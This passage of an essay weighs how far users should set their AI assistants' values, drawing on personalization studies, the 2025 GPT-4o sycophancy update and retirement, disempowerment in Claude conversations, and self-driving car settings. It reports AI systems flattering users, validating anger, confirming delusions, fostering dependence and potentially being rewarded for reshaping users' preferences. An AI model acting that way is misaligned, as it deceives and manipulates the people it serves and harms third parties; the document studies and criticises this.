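One proposal sets bounds in three tiers. The law rules out content such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or developer community sets its own limits, and users may adjust whatever is left. One developer might let users have a far-right or far-left assistant, while another might allow only centrist ones.

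This tiered scheme has held up well as a description of the industry, and OpenAI's order of authority is structured similarly. It also shares that order's weakness as an account of legitimacy, because Kirk and colleagues expect companies to define the second tier partly for reasons of strategy and profit.

Personalization can also weaken the bounds a provider sets in general training. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of personalizing a model on three sets of preference data and found that personalization could introduce up to 20% "safety misalignment". A provider therefore has to check that its bounds still hold after fitting models to millions of individuals.

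### Do people prefer a model trained on their own ratings?

Researchers usually test personalization on simulated users, meaning AI models that play the part of people. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to real ones. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had talked with chatbots and rated their replies for a dataset called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk with four models without knowing which was which:

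- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta;
- the same model after further training, or fine-tuning, on everybody's PRISM ratings pooled together;
- the same model fine-tuned so that it also learned a short code for each participant from her own ratings;
- a Llama model that received a written description of the participant at the start of the conversation, which resembles how most commercial assistants personalize.

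Each participant held conversations on an open topic, something that mattered to her, a controversial subject and her emotional wellbeing. After seeing one reply from each model, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the ordinary one 22.0% and the one with the written description 17.7%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. After the full conversations, they rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points higher than the ordinary one on a 100-point scale, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher.

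Training on people's ratings helped, but identifying who gave each rating added only about a point and a half. Participants said they would pay only ten cents a week more for individual tuning than for pooled tuning.

One possible explanation is that people agree about most of what makes a reply good. A pooled model would then already serve them well, and the case for user sovereignty would concern only a narrow range of questions. Another is that the pooled model personalizes its replies without being designed to. Someone who asks about prayer probably wants the kind of reply that other people who ask about prayer want, and a model can learn that from the question alone. Kirk and colleagues think this may have happened, because the PRISM raters were so varied. If it did, a person whose views are unusual among those who ask the same question would still need her own model.

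The poor results for written descriptions deserve less weight. Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not refine their prompts, and much of the disadvantage came from shorter replies, which participants liked less. Longer replies also helped the fine-tuned models, though the individually tuned one kept an advantage after the researchers controlled for length. Fine-tuning also made replies more sycophantic, which participants favored, so some of the gain may come from flattery.

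The experiment raises a harder problem for the premise that an adult's choices are the best guide to her values, because individual participants' choices were often inconsistent. People rated and ranked the same four conversations, but they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favorite in fewer than 40% of cases. A developer who wants to follow a user's choices therefore has to decide which choices count, and in doing so already exercises a little authority over her.

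On a 100-point scale of acceptability, participants gave 74 to methods that learn from what users deliberately tell the system, such as ratings and stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits. This fits the argument for user sovereignty, in which a user's authority passes to her assistant through her choices. A system might infer her preferences accurately without her having chosen anything.

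Simulated users do not solve the problem. When GPT-4o simulated each participant using their actual conversations, it picked the participant's favorite model 40% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

### Whose values are easiest to learn

Averages across participants can't show whether personalization works equally well for everyone, and other studies suggest that it doesn't. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how often reward models predicted the choices of users with common and uncommon preferences on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. Their own method, PAFO, trains a specialist model for each group and then teaches a single model to match the specialists. P-RLHF is an earlier method, which Kirk and colleagues used for their individually tuned model.

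| Reward model | Personal-LLM: minority / majority | DSP: minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 57% / 88% | 31% / 79% |
| P-RLHF | 70% / 89% | 70% / 78% |
| PAFO | 75% / 91% | 74% / 79% |

On DSP, the pooled model did worse than chance for the minority, much as in the invented example. Adding the user as an input greatly improved accuracy for the minority and barely reduced it for the majority, which supports Gârbacea's argument. But a gap between the groups remained on both benchmarks, and other methods that took the user as an input did no better than pooling. One of them, GPO, correctly predicted minority choices on Personal-LLM only 34% of the time. Zhao and colleagues trace the gap to the training data, in which common preferences appear more often and more consistently. Larger models won't necessarily close it. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward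 models predict individual preferences, a 20-billion-parameter model did worse in all three subject areas than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Unequal service comes from the model's existing character as well as from rarity. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to fit models to people's values directly. They used a standard questionnaire that scores a person on 19 values, such as tolerance, security, achievement and power. From 959 Americans who had filled it in, they selected 152 whose profiles differed as much as possible. They also wrote, with an AI's help, 1,501 situations in which two values conflict and somebody wants advice.

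For each situation, their system identifies which values are at stake, picks the two that matter most to the user and steers the reply toward them. The researchers then had another AI model judge how strongly each reply expressed each value, and compared the resulting ranking with the user's own using a correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

An ordinary Llama model scored 0.13. The score stayed at 0.13 when the prompt included the user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which is a good reason not to treat demographics as a stand-in for values. Including the user's whole value profile instead raised the score to 0.29, and including only the two relevant values raised it to 0.37. The best method combined the two-value prompt with fine-tuning and scored 0.52.

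Even with the best method, the fit depended on which value the user put first. Correlations ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 across the 19 possible top values. Models fit people who put care for others or tolerance first better than people who put achievement, status, power or wealth first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that general training makes models prosocial and cautious by default, which makes them harder to steer toward ambition.

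These numbers probably overstate what a user would notice. When people read replies from the simpler method, which only named the two values in the prompt, they rated the targeted values 4.62 out of 6, compared with 4.44 for the ordinary model. The direction of the inequality is still plausible, and it also appeared in a commercial Google model.

Some readers will welcome this tilt, because third parties may benefit if an assistant is a little reluctant to help people dominate others. But the questionnaire's self-enhancing values include ordinary ambition, and a nurse who wants to know how to become head of her department threatens nobody. An assistant that serves her less faithfully than her more self-effacing colleague is not neutral between them by Alan Patten's test of equal accommodation. A provider could openly set a bound on the pursuit of power, but the provider and the nurse may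 both be unaware of a tilt left over from training.

Kirk and colleagues warned in 2024 that people from minority communities might have to do the most work to adapt a system whose defaults suit other people. Under user sovereignty, everyone has the same authority over their own assistant, but some people will have to correct theirs much more often before it does what they want.

### Five days of personalized advice

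An assistant that fits its user better might also gain more influence over her. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions. In the control condition, the chatbot received no information about them. In the memory condition, it received summaries of their earlier conversations. In the survey condition, it received a summary of a long questionnaire about their lives and personalities, which everyone had filled in beforehand.

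Most changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot, told it more, and thought it more competent and useful. Average closeness did not differ significantly between the groups (4.16 in the control group, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey). Personalization also had no detectable effect on how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI in a separate task, or on how much they regretted sharing information.

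Personalization did have some effect on advice-taking and disclosure. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by roughly 0.4 of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous for a chatbot to know them so soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory chatbot had nothing to remember. Both personalized versions were given the same instructions for tailoring their replies, which may have put people off. The survey group's willingness to take advice later rose faster than the control group's.

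The number of personal details in the memory group's messages grew faster than in the control group's, although the memory group did not report sharing more. People in both groups also ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice. The survey group showed little of this decline. Akbulut and colleagues think a chatbot that draws on a file of facts seems more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a friend, but they did not test that explanation.

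For user sovereignty, the effect of mere exposure matters more than the differences between groups. A user cannot avoid an assistant's influence by withholding personal information, since participants came to trust the anonymous version just as fast. The trial gives little support to fears that personalization greatly multiplies an assistant's influence, at least over five days. Neither personalized group had decided how its chatbot should behave, and the researchers had presented the questionnaire as an eligibility check. The trial therefore tested inferred personalization and provides little evidence about an assistant whose values the user has set on purpose.

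### Should an adviser follow its user's values as they change?

Even an assistant that had learned a person's values exactly would have to decide what to do when those values seemed to change. The philosopher Benjamin Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, calls this the anchoring problem. The assistant can "drop anchor" by holding to the values its user began with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values the user professes now.

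Lang gives the example of a lapsed vegetarian who has told her adviser that she wants to give up meat for good. While traveling, she asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds her of her aim, and she replies that this isn't who she is. Lang sees three possible explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have really changed her mind, or she may still hold the value and be disowning it because the food is tempting.

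Each simple policy fails in one of these cases. An adviser that always defends her existing values would hold her to a conviction she has outgrown. One that always follows her changing views would help her talk herself out of anything difficult. The adviser may not be able to tell which case it faces, because sincere change and excuse-making can sound the same. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. An adviser loyal to Huck's considered beliefs would have told him to turn the man in.

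Lang proposes what he calls co-reasoning. The adviser should normally support the values that its user has endorsed after deliberation, but it should also let her challenge them. When her words or conduct don't match her earlier aims, it should ask whether she ever held the value, what has changed, and whether she has managed things before that she had found too demanding. The more abrupt, important and unexplained the change, the more it should ask of her before it revises its picture of who she wants to be, though she remains free to eat the meat.

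Such an adviser is appealing, and better than an assistant that simply agrees, but it fits awkwardly with user sovereignty because it may refuse to update its account of her values until she has justified the change. Lang himself points out that people may revise their wills, divorce and withdraw consent. An adult who rewrites her will doesn't first have to persuade the old will's executor that she means it. In a version closer to Mill's treatment of the unsafe bridge, the adviser would ask its questions and then accept her answer, even if it found the answer weak. It would sometimes accept excuses, but she would have the final say.

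One good reason for the adviser to wait a little before updating is that talking with a chatbot can briefly shift the priorities a person reports. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people who faced real dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read fixed AI-written considerations. The researchers told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or argue for any value, but people who talked with them still reported priorities that leaned more toward personal interests, especially success and status, than the control group's did. The effect was small to medium (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had nearly vanished by the next task.

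An assistant that refitted itself to its user straight after such a conversation would be learning partly from its own effect on her. Over many conversations it might lead her somewhere while appearing to follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the same point about training. Standard methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed, and when they don't, those methods can reward a system for changing its user into someone easier to satisfy, or for keeping her as she is. A delay guards against passing shifts, but not against slow ones. It may not cost much, since 92% of the returning PRISM participants said that what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. (Seeing their own words again may have encouraged them to agree.)

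In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Matthieu Queloz (2025) objects that co-reasoning is not a conversation between equals and argues that preventing domination should come before helping people reach their aspirations. An adviser with perfect recall can always tell its user that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and the user may find that hard to resist even when the adviser is wrong. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2026) replies that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that thirty friends who all remembered the same thing, or a shelf of old diaries, would put the user under the same pressure.

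The comparison holds for the evidence but not for who controls it, because nobody owns all thirty friends or can edit a diary remotely. Lang's design lets the adviser take in information only from its user, so that a company or a state could not insert its own aims into the conversation. He grants that making companies comply is a separate matter, and that it would be hard to verify that an adviser was not secretly serving somebody else's values.

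## GPT-4o and the difference between what users approve and what they value

An assistant can serve its user badly even when nobody has given it a hidden aim. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' ratings. Four days after starting the release, the company began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. The users who tried the update in advance had liked it, which makes the episode a hard test for the premise that an adult's choices are the best guide to her values and her good.

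### The update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update combined several changes, each of which had looked good on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Since users sometimes favor agreeable replies, their ratings probably made the problem worse.

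Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had some warning. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the standard tests, which looked good, measured it. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, which it later described as "the wrong call". It released the update on April 24 and 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 to limit the damage, and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

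OpenAI pooled users' ratings, so a user who enjoyed hearing that his business idea was brilliant helped to change the assistant for people who had never asked for praise. Hardly anyone had chosen a flattering assistant for themselves. Users also helped to end the episode. Although their ratings had favored the update, many of their comments opposed it, and OpenAI counted user feedback among its reasons for acting and thanked those who had "spoken up". The episode is therefore weak evidence that users are poor judges and that experts should decide for them.

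OpenAI concluded that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". A thumbs-up carries no explanation, so somebody has to interpret it. But a company that interprets its users' approval has more control over the result than the users do.

### Clicks and reflection

Suppose a woman has quarreled with her sister about their mother's care, and she asks an assistant whether she was right to hang up. She gives the reply a thumbs-up if it tells her she was setting a healthy boundary, but she may not if it asks what sort of week her sister had been having. Yet she also wants to stay close to her sister, and on a calmer day she might find the question more useful. Her rating reflects how the reply felt when she read it, which can differ from what she prefers on reflection, meaning what she would still prefer after thinking about the facts, the likely consequences and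 the other things she cares about.

What users approve of is often also what they value. A user may want comfort after a funeral and still think a month later that it was what she needed. Warmth becomes sycophancy only when it makes a response less accurate or its advice worse.

The idea of a reflective preference can also be abused, since anyone who wants to overrule the woman can claim to speak for her calmer self. A provider that acts on its guess about what she would want on reflection is again choosing her values for her. Under user sovereignty, a reflective preference counts only if she states it herself or can at least inspect and reject it.

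OpenAI made a measurement error when it treated momentary liking as something more. A deeper problem arises if the assistant changes what its users approve of. The woman's approval can authorize an assistant's values only if it expresses her own judgment. A flattering assistant alters that judgment by making her more certain that she was right and more willing to trust the adviser who agreed. Her approval is then partly the assistant's own work, so the provider cannot cite it as independent permission.

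As it stands, this argument would also count against our approval of friends, teachers and novels, since they too shape the standards by which we judge them. Hayek made this point against Galbraith. A better test is whether the person would still approve after learning how their approval came about. Someone who loves Bach because of a good teacher will not mind being told so, but the woman might mind a great deal if she learned that the assistant would have agreed with her sister too.

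### What flattering advice does to a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this kind of agreement is, then tested what it does to people. Across 11 models from 2025 or earlier, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly, all judged by the community to have done so, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

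The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read one reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, they recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, say they instructed the chatbot, GPT-4o, to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

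| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Repairing the quarrel meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing something about oneself. Half of the participants who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault in letters they wrote to the other person, compared with three quarters of the rest. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again.

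Flattery swayed participants just as much whatever the tone of the reply and whether or not it was labelled as written by an AI, although they trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it. A notice saying "you are talking to an AI" would therefore probably not protect anyone. Telling people beforehand that the adviser had instructions to agree with them might have worked better, but the researchers did not test this.

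The experiment with labels was a replication that the team added after releasing the first version of the paper. Akbulut and colleagues also mention a 2026 follow-up by Ibrahim and colleagues, who exposed people to sycophantic advice over a longer period and found that it made them less satisfied with human company.

These experiments compared praise with condemnation, which limits what they show about user sovereignty. Some of the difference may come from criticized people becoming more contrite, rather than from flattered people becoming less so. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The ratings have the same limitation. Most people would prefer an adviser who supports them to one who finds them morally unacceptable, but this does not show that they prefer flattery to tactful candor.

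The live experiment was the most realistic, but the quarrels in it were ambiguous, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. Outsiders had at least judged the imagined quarrels, though only on Reddit. In those cases, people rated advice more highly when most outsiders would have thought it worse, which is a problem for anyone who treats approval as a guide to what is good for users.

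If the woman never apologizes, her sister also loses out, because she gets no apology and may lose the relationship. The sister is not part of the conversation, and flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. So the assistant's reply can affect a third party even when the quarrel looks like the user's own affair.

It is less clear how far this harm limits the woman's authority. People have always been free to complain to a friend who takes their side, and they don't owe a sibling a fair hearing in every private conversation. The sister's interest strengthens the case for making candor the default, but it isn't enough to justify forbidding the woman to change that default.

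### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Experiments can show that flattery influences people, but not how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. By values they mean principles that guide a person across many situations, as opposed to "shallow preferences". Relying on someone else's judgment does not by itself count as disempowerment, because a patient who follows a good doctor's advice may be getting exactly what she values.

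A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models flag conversations in which the assistant confirmed delusions or invented facts, or in which users had it make moral judgments, make personal decisions, or write personal messages for them. In some of these conversations, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic interest and how many hours to wait before sending them.

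Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300 by Anthropic's summary. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

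Sharma and colleagues also looked at a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The ratings differed, however, when the transcript contained signs that harm had actually happened. People who had acted against their own values gave fewer thumbs-up than average. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But people who had adopted false beliefs, such as that the police were secretly watching them, gave more thumbs-up than average, and most still held those beliefs. Ratings can therefore reveal harm that users notice, but not harm such as a false belief, which users don't recognize as false while they hold it.

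This evidence comes from real use and agrees with the experiments, but it is not conclusive because only some users rate conversations, they rate each one as a whole, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. Picking the replies it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. This suggests that training on preferences does not have to make an assistant more disempowering, but ordinary preference training may do little to make it less so.

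Sharma and colleagues still argue that each person has to discover her own values, rather than have companies choose better ones for her. They argue that an AI that substitutes its own judgment for hers risks disempowering her, "however well-intentioned" it is.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. By then GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and some described the loss as if they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

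On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, six months after restoring it. OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and liked its warmth. It added that newer models now offered more control over personality and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Business and education customers kept limited access until April 3 (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*). Developers can still use some versions, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access ends on January 14, 2027.

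The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after OpenAI retired the model. In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that one supporter had proposed a compromise in which OpenAI would release the finished model for people to run themselves but keep its training methods secret, much as a restaurant can serve a dish without publishing the recipe.

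These protests can be read as the flattery problem on a larger scale. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On this reading, OpenAI should discount the protesters' devotion because the model's flattery produced it.

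An obvious objection is that this is paternalistic and that the protesters knew what they wanted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzes 1,482 of their posts and finds signs of personal attachment in 402, or 27%. Many others were about work and choice. Some people had built their work routines around GPT-4o and lost it without notice, and some found GPT-5 less creative. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." Even those who grieved often asked for a choice. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a Japanese user who had cried all morning asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

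The reply is persuasive. A thumbs-up takes a second, whereas these people had used both models, gave reasons for preferring one, and in some cases campaigned for more than a year. That is about as close to a reflective preference as an outsider can observe. They also weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier with a public explanation. If a company could dismiss their wishes because its product had made them fond of it, it could dismiss any user's objection to losing an assistant she liked.

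Some of the distress may also have had little to do with flattery, since people dislike losing any tool they know well. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users again called the change painful and the replacement inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*).

Paternalism is a fairer charge against some of the commentary than against OpenAI, which mostly gave practical reasons for retiring the model. A company may stop selling a product that few people use, but the 0.1% figure is less decisive than it sounds. If it counts people on free plans, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. Since more than 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, it could also mean several hundred thousand users. Markets are supposed to serve minorities of that size, but only OpenAI had GPT-4o, so no rival could sell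 it to these users.

The April withdrawal overrode much less. Users had not selected the update, so removing it took away nothing they had deliberately chosen. The premise that people are their own best judges is strongest for choices they make deliberately and can explain, and it is a mistake to defend every click in order to protect those choices.

### Remedies that leave the user in charge

After April 2025, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to treat bad behavior in a model as a reason to delay its release. It also added settings for tone and warmth to ChatGPT. These settings are useful, but Cheng and colleagues found that flattery works just as well in a neutral tone, so a user who turns down the warmth may still get an assistant that flatters her. ChatGPT needs a separate setting for candor, which would let her ask it to look for the weak point in her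 plan or to present the other side's case before giving an opinion.

On a calm day, the woman could also instruct her assistant in advance to ask what her sister would say before it takes a side. The instruction would then apply when she is furious and would be unlikely to write it. Lang's anchoring problem returns when she tells the assistant to forget the instruction and agree with her. It could remind her of the instruction once and then do as she asks, or she could decide in advance that any change takes effect the next morning. Such a delay is not paternalism because she set it herself, although she can always get around it by opening a different chatbot.

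Such instructions help only the people who write them, and the people who most enjoy flattery have the least reason to write them. A provider could ask every user at the start how the assistant should handle disagreement, with no answer preselected. The provider would still write the question, but users would at least know they had a choice.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with users from time to time, as people do in a relationship. A provider could also ask for ratings a week after a conversation, when the woman knows how the call to her sister went. This would catch much of the advice that people come to regret. It would do little for someone who still believes that the police are watching him, because he would probably still approve of the conversation a week later. This is a limit of user sovereignty itself, which gives a person authority over the values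 behind her advice but gives neither her nor her assistant authority over the facts.

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test for sycophancy before release. If the results were published, buyers could compare how often each assistant sides with its user. The researchers doubt the market will solve the problem alone, because flattery brings people back. They may be right, but buyers have had little chance to avoid a fault they could not see.

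### Minors and people in distress

These remedies assume that users are adults who can reflect. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its chatbots in a way that made children dependent on them and had failed to protect her son. Other families brought similar suits, and in November 2025 the company stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters. Even under the argument for user sovereignty, a child's attachment to a chatbot does not give its maker the authority to keep offering it.

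Adults in crisis are a harder case, because they keep their rights while their judgment may be failing. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and they argue that in an acute crisis a person's immediate safety should come before their empowerment. Mill made a similar exception for people too agitated to think. But a provider has to infer a crisis from what someone types, and if it does so too readily, it will treat ordinary sadness as a reason to override the person's choices.

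Choosing in advance could help here too. Some people with bipolar disorder already write directives, while they are well, about how doctors should treat them during an episode. Someone who does this could also tell her assistant not to encourage sudden spending plans or projects that keep her up all night, and to suggest that she call her brother.

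## Letting drivers choose how a self-driving car treats other people

A driver who sets how much danger a self-driving car may impose on pedestrians is making a decision about the pedestrians' lives, whereas a woman who tells her assistant to suggest calling her brother is deciding about her own. Philosophers and lawyers argued over such car settings years before ChatGPT existed, and theirs is probably the earliest detailed debate about letting users set a machine's values. The settings test the Own affair premise, which holds that what a person's assistant does mainly concerns that person.

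### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a car with a dial that its passenger sets in advance. The dial matters only when an accident is unavoidable and the passenger's life is at stake. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In the impartial position, it counts every life equally and takes the course that kills the fewest people. In the egoistic position, it saves its passengers, however many pedestrians die.

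Real emergencies involve probabilities, so they also describe a continuous dial. The passenger gives her own life a weight x between 0 and 1, and the other person's life gets the rest. Suppose swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and holding course would kill the other person with probability q. The car holds its course when

x × p > (1 − x) × q

A passenger who gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a stranger's 0.4 values her life at one and a half times the stranger's. Suppose she has a probability p = 0.5 of dying if the car swerves, and the stranger has a probability q = 0.9 of dying if it doesn't. Her weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and the stranger's is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If q falls to 0.7, the stranger's weighted risk falls to 0.28 and the car holds its course, although an impartial car would still swerve because 0.5 is less than 0.7.

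The case for giving passengers this choice is partly legal. Many legal systems recognize a defense of necessity, which excuses people who harm someone else to escape a serious danger that they did not create and cannot otherwise avoid. A driver who kills several pedestrians because swerving would have killed her may escape punishment under this defense. A programmer who writes the same decision into a car probably cannot use it, because he was never in danger. The dial lets the person whose life is at stake make the decision, though she might still have to pay compensation.

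Contissa and colleagues also give practical reasons for letting passengers choose. If the state requires impartial cars, many people may refuse to use them and lose the cars' other safety benefits. If manufacturers choose, competition for buyers will push them to make egoistic cars. A passenger with a dial could choose the impartial setting when she is alone and the egoistic one when she is with a child.

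The legal argument is weaker than the practical one, because necessity requires a present danger and a passenger who sets the dial in her driveway is not in one. We sympathize with a driver who saves herself largely because she had no time to think, but this passenger did. Contissa and colleagues accept that some settings may be too selfish for the law to excuse. At a weight of 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% chance of death. They leave each legal system to decide how much selfishness to allow, and say that a manufacturer whose dial permits an illegal choice should be liable along with the passenger.

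### A prisoner's dilemma on the road

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued that one mandatory setting would be better for everyone, including drivers who would rather choose their own. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a slide presentation of their paper, lists arguments for personal choice: it respects autonomy, and neither governments nor carmakers have the moral authority to decide for everyone. These are close to the premises of user sovereignty. Gogoll and Müller object that free choice is likely to create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

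An invented example shows how this happens. Ruth and Carl each own a self-driving car. Over its working life, each car has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting an emergency in which it must endanger either its own driver or the other driver. Swerving kills the car's own driver 20% of the time and leaves the other driver unharmed. Holding course kills the other driver 60% of the time and leaves the car's own driver unharmed. An impartial car therefore swerves, and an egoistic car holds its course. The table gives each driver's risk of death, in chances out of 10,000.

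| | Carl chooses impartial | Carl chooses egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth chooses impartial** | Ruth 2, Carl 2 | Ruth 8, Carl 0 |
| **Ruth chooses egoistic** | Ruth 0, Carl 8 | Ruth 6, Carl 6 |

Choosing the egoistic setting reduces Ruth's risk from 2 to 0 if Carl's car is impartial, and from 8 to 6 if his car is egoistic. The same is true for Carl, so both choose the egoistic setting and each faces a risk of 6. If both had chosen the impartial setting, each would have faced a risk of 2.

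A promise between the two drivers would not help much, because each would gain by breaking it and neither can see the other's dial. A law that made every car impartial would cut each driver's risk by two thirds, so both have a selfish reason to support it.

Ruth's egoistic setting lowers her risk by 2 and raises Carl's by 6. Economists call his extra risk an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people who did not make the choice. Carl could offer to pay Ruth to change her setting, but strangers can't negotiate before their cars meet.

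The result doesn't depend on these numbers or on extreme selfishness. A car that favors its passenger even slightly acts differently from an impartial car only when holding course endangers the other person more than swerving endangers the passenger, so every decision the setting changes raises the total expected number of deaths. A legal cap on selfishness would limit this loss but not remove it. In the example, Ruth's car holds its course only if she weights her own life above 0.75, so a cap at that level would protect Carl but wouldn't protect the other person in every emergency.

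Pan also gives a version with three people in two cars, in which an average of 1.5 people die under selfish settings and one dies under a mandatory setting. These figures hold if one person rides alone, the other two ride together, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides who dies. A selfish car with one occupant kills two people, and a selfish car with two occupants kills one. Under the mandatory setting, the person riding alone always dies. If nobody knows beforehand who will ride alone, the mandatory setting lowers everyone's chance of death from a half to a third.

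This argument is awkward for user sovereignty because it accepts that people are good judges of their own interests. Ruth and Carl each choose correctly, given the options, but they would both be better off if neither had the choice.

The argument works less well for people who never drive. Carl gets safety from Ruth's car in return for giving up his own selfish setting. A pedestrian has no setting to give up, so drivers who care only about themselves have no reason to include her in the bargain. Her protection has to rest on something like Mill's harm principle, which does not depend on what drivers would agree to.

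### Which cars people approve of and which they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found something close to this conflict in six online surveys of Americans in 2015. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved. In another survey, only 23% supported sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

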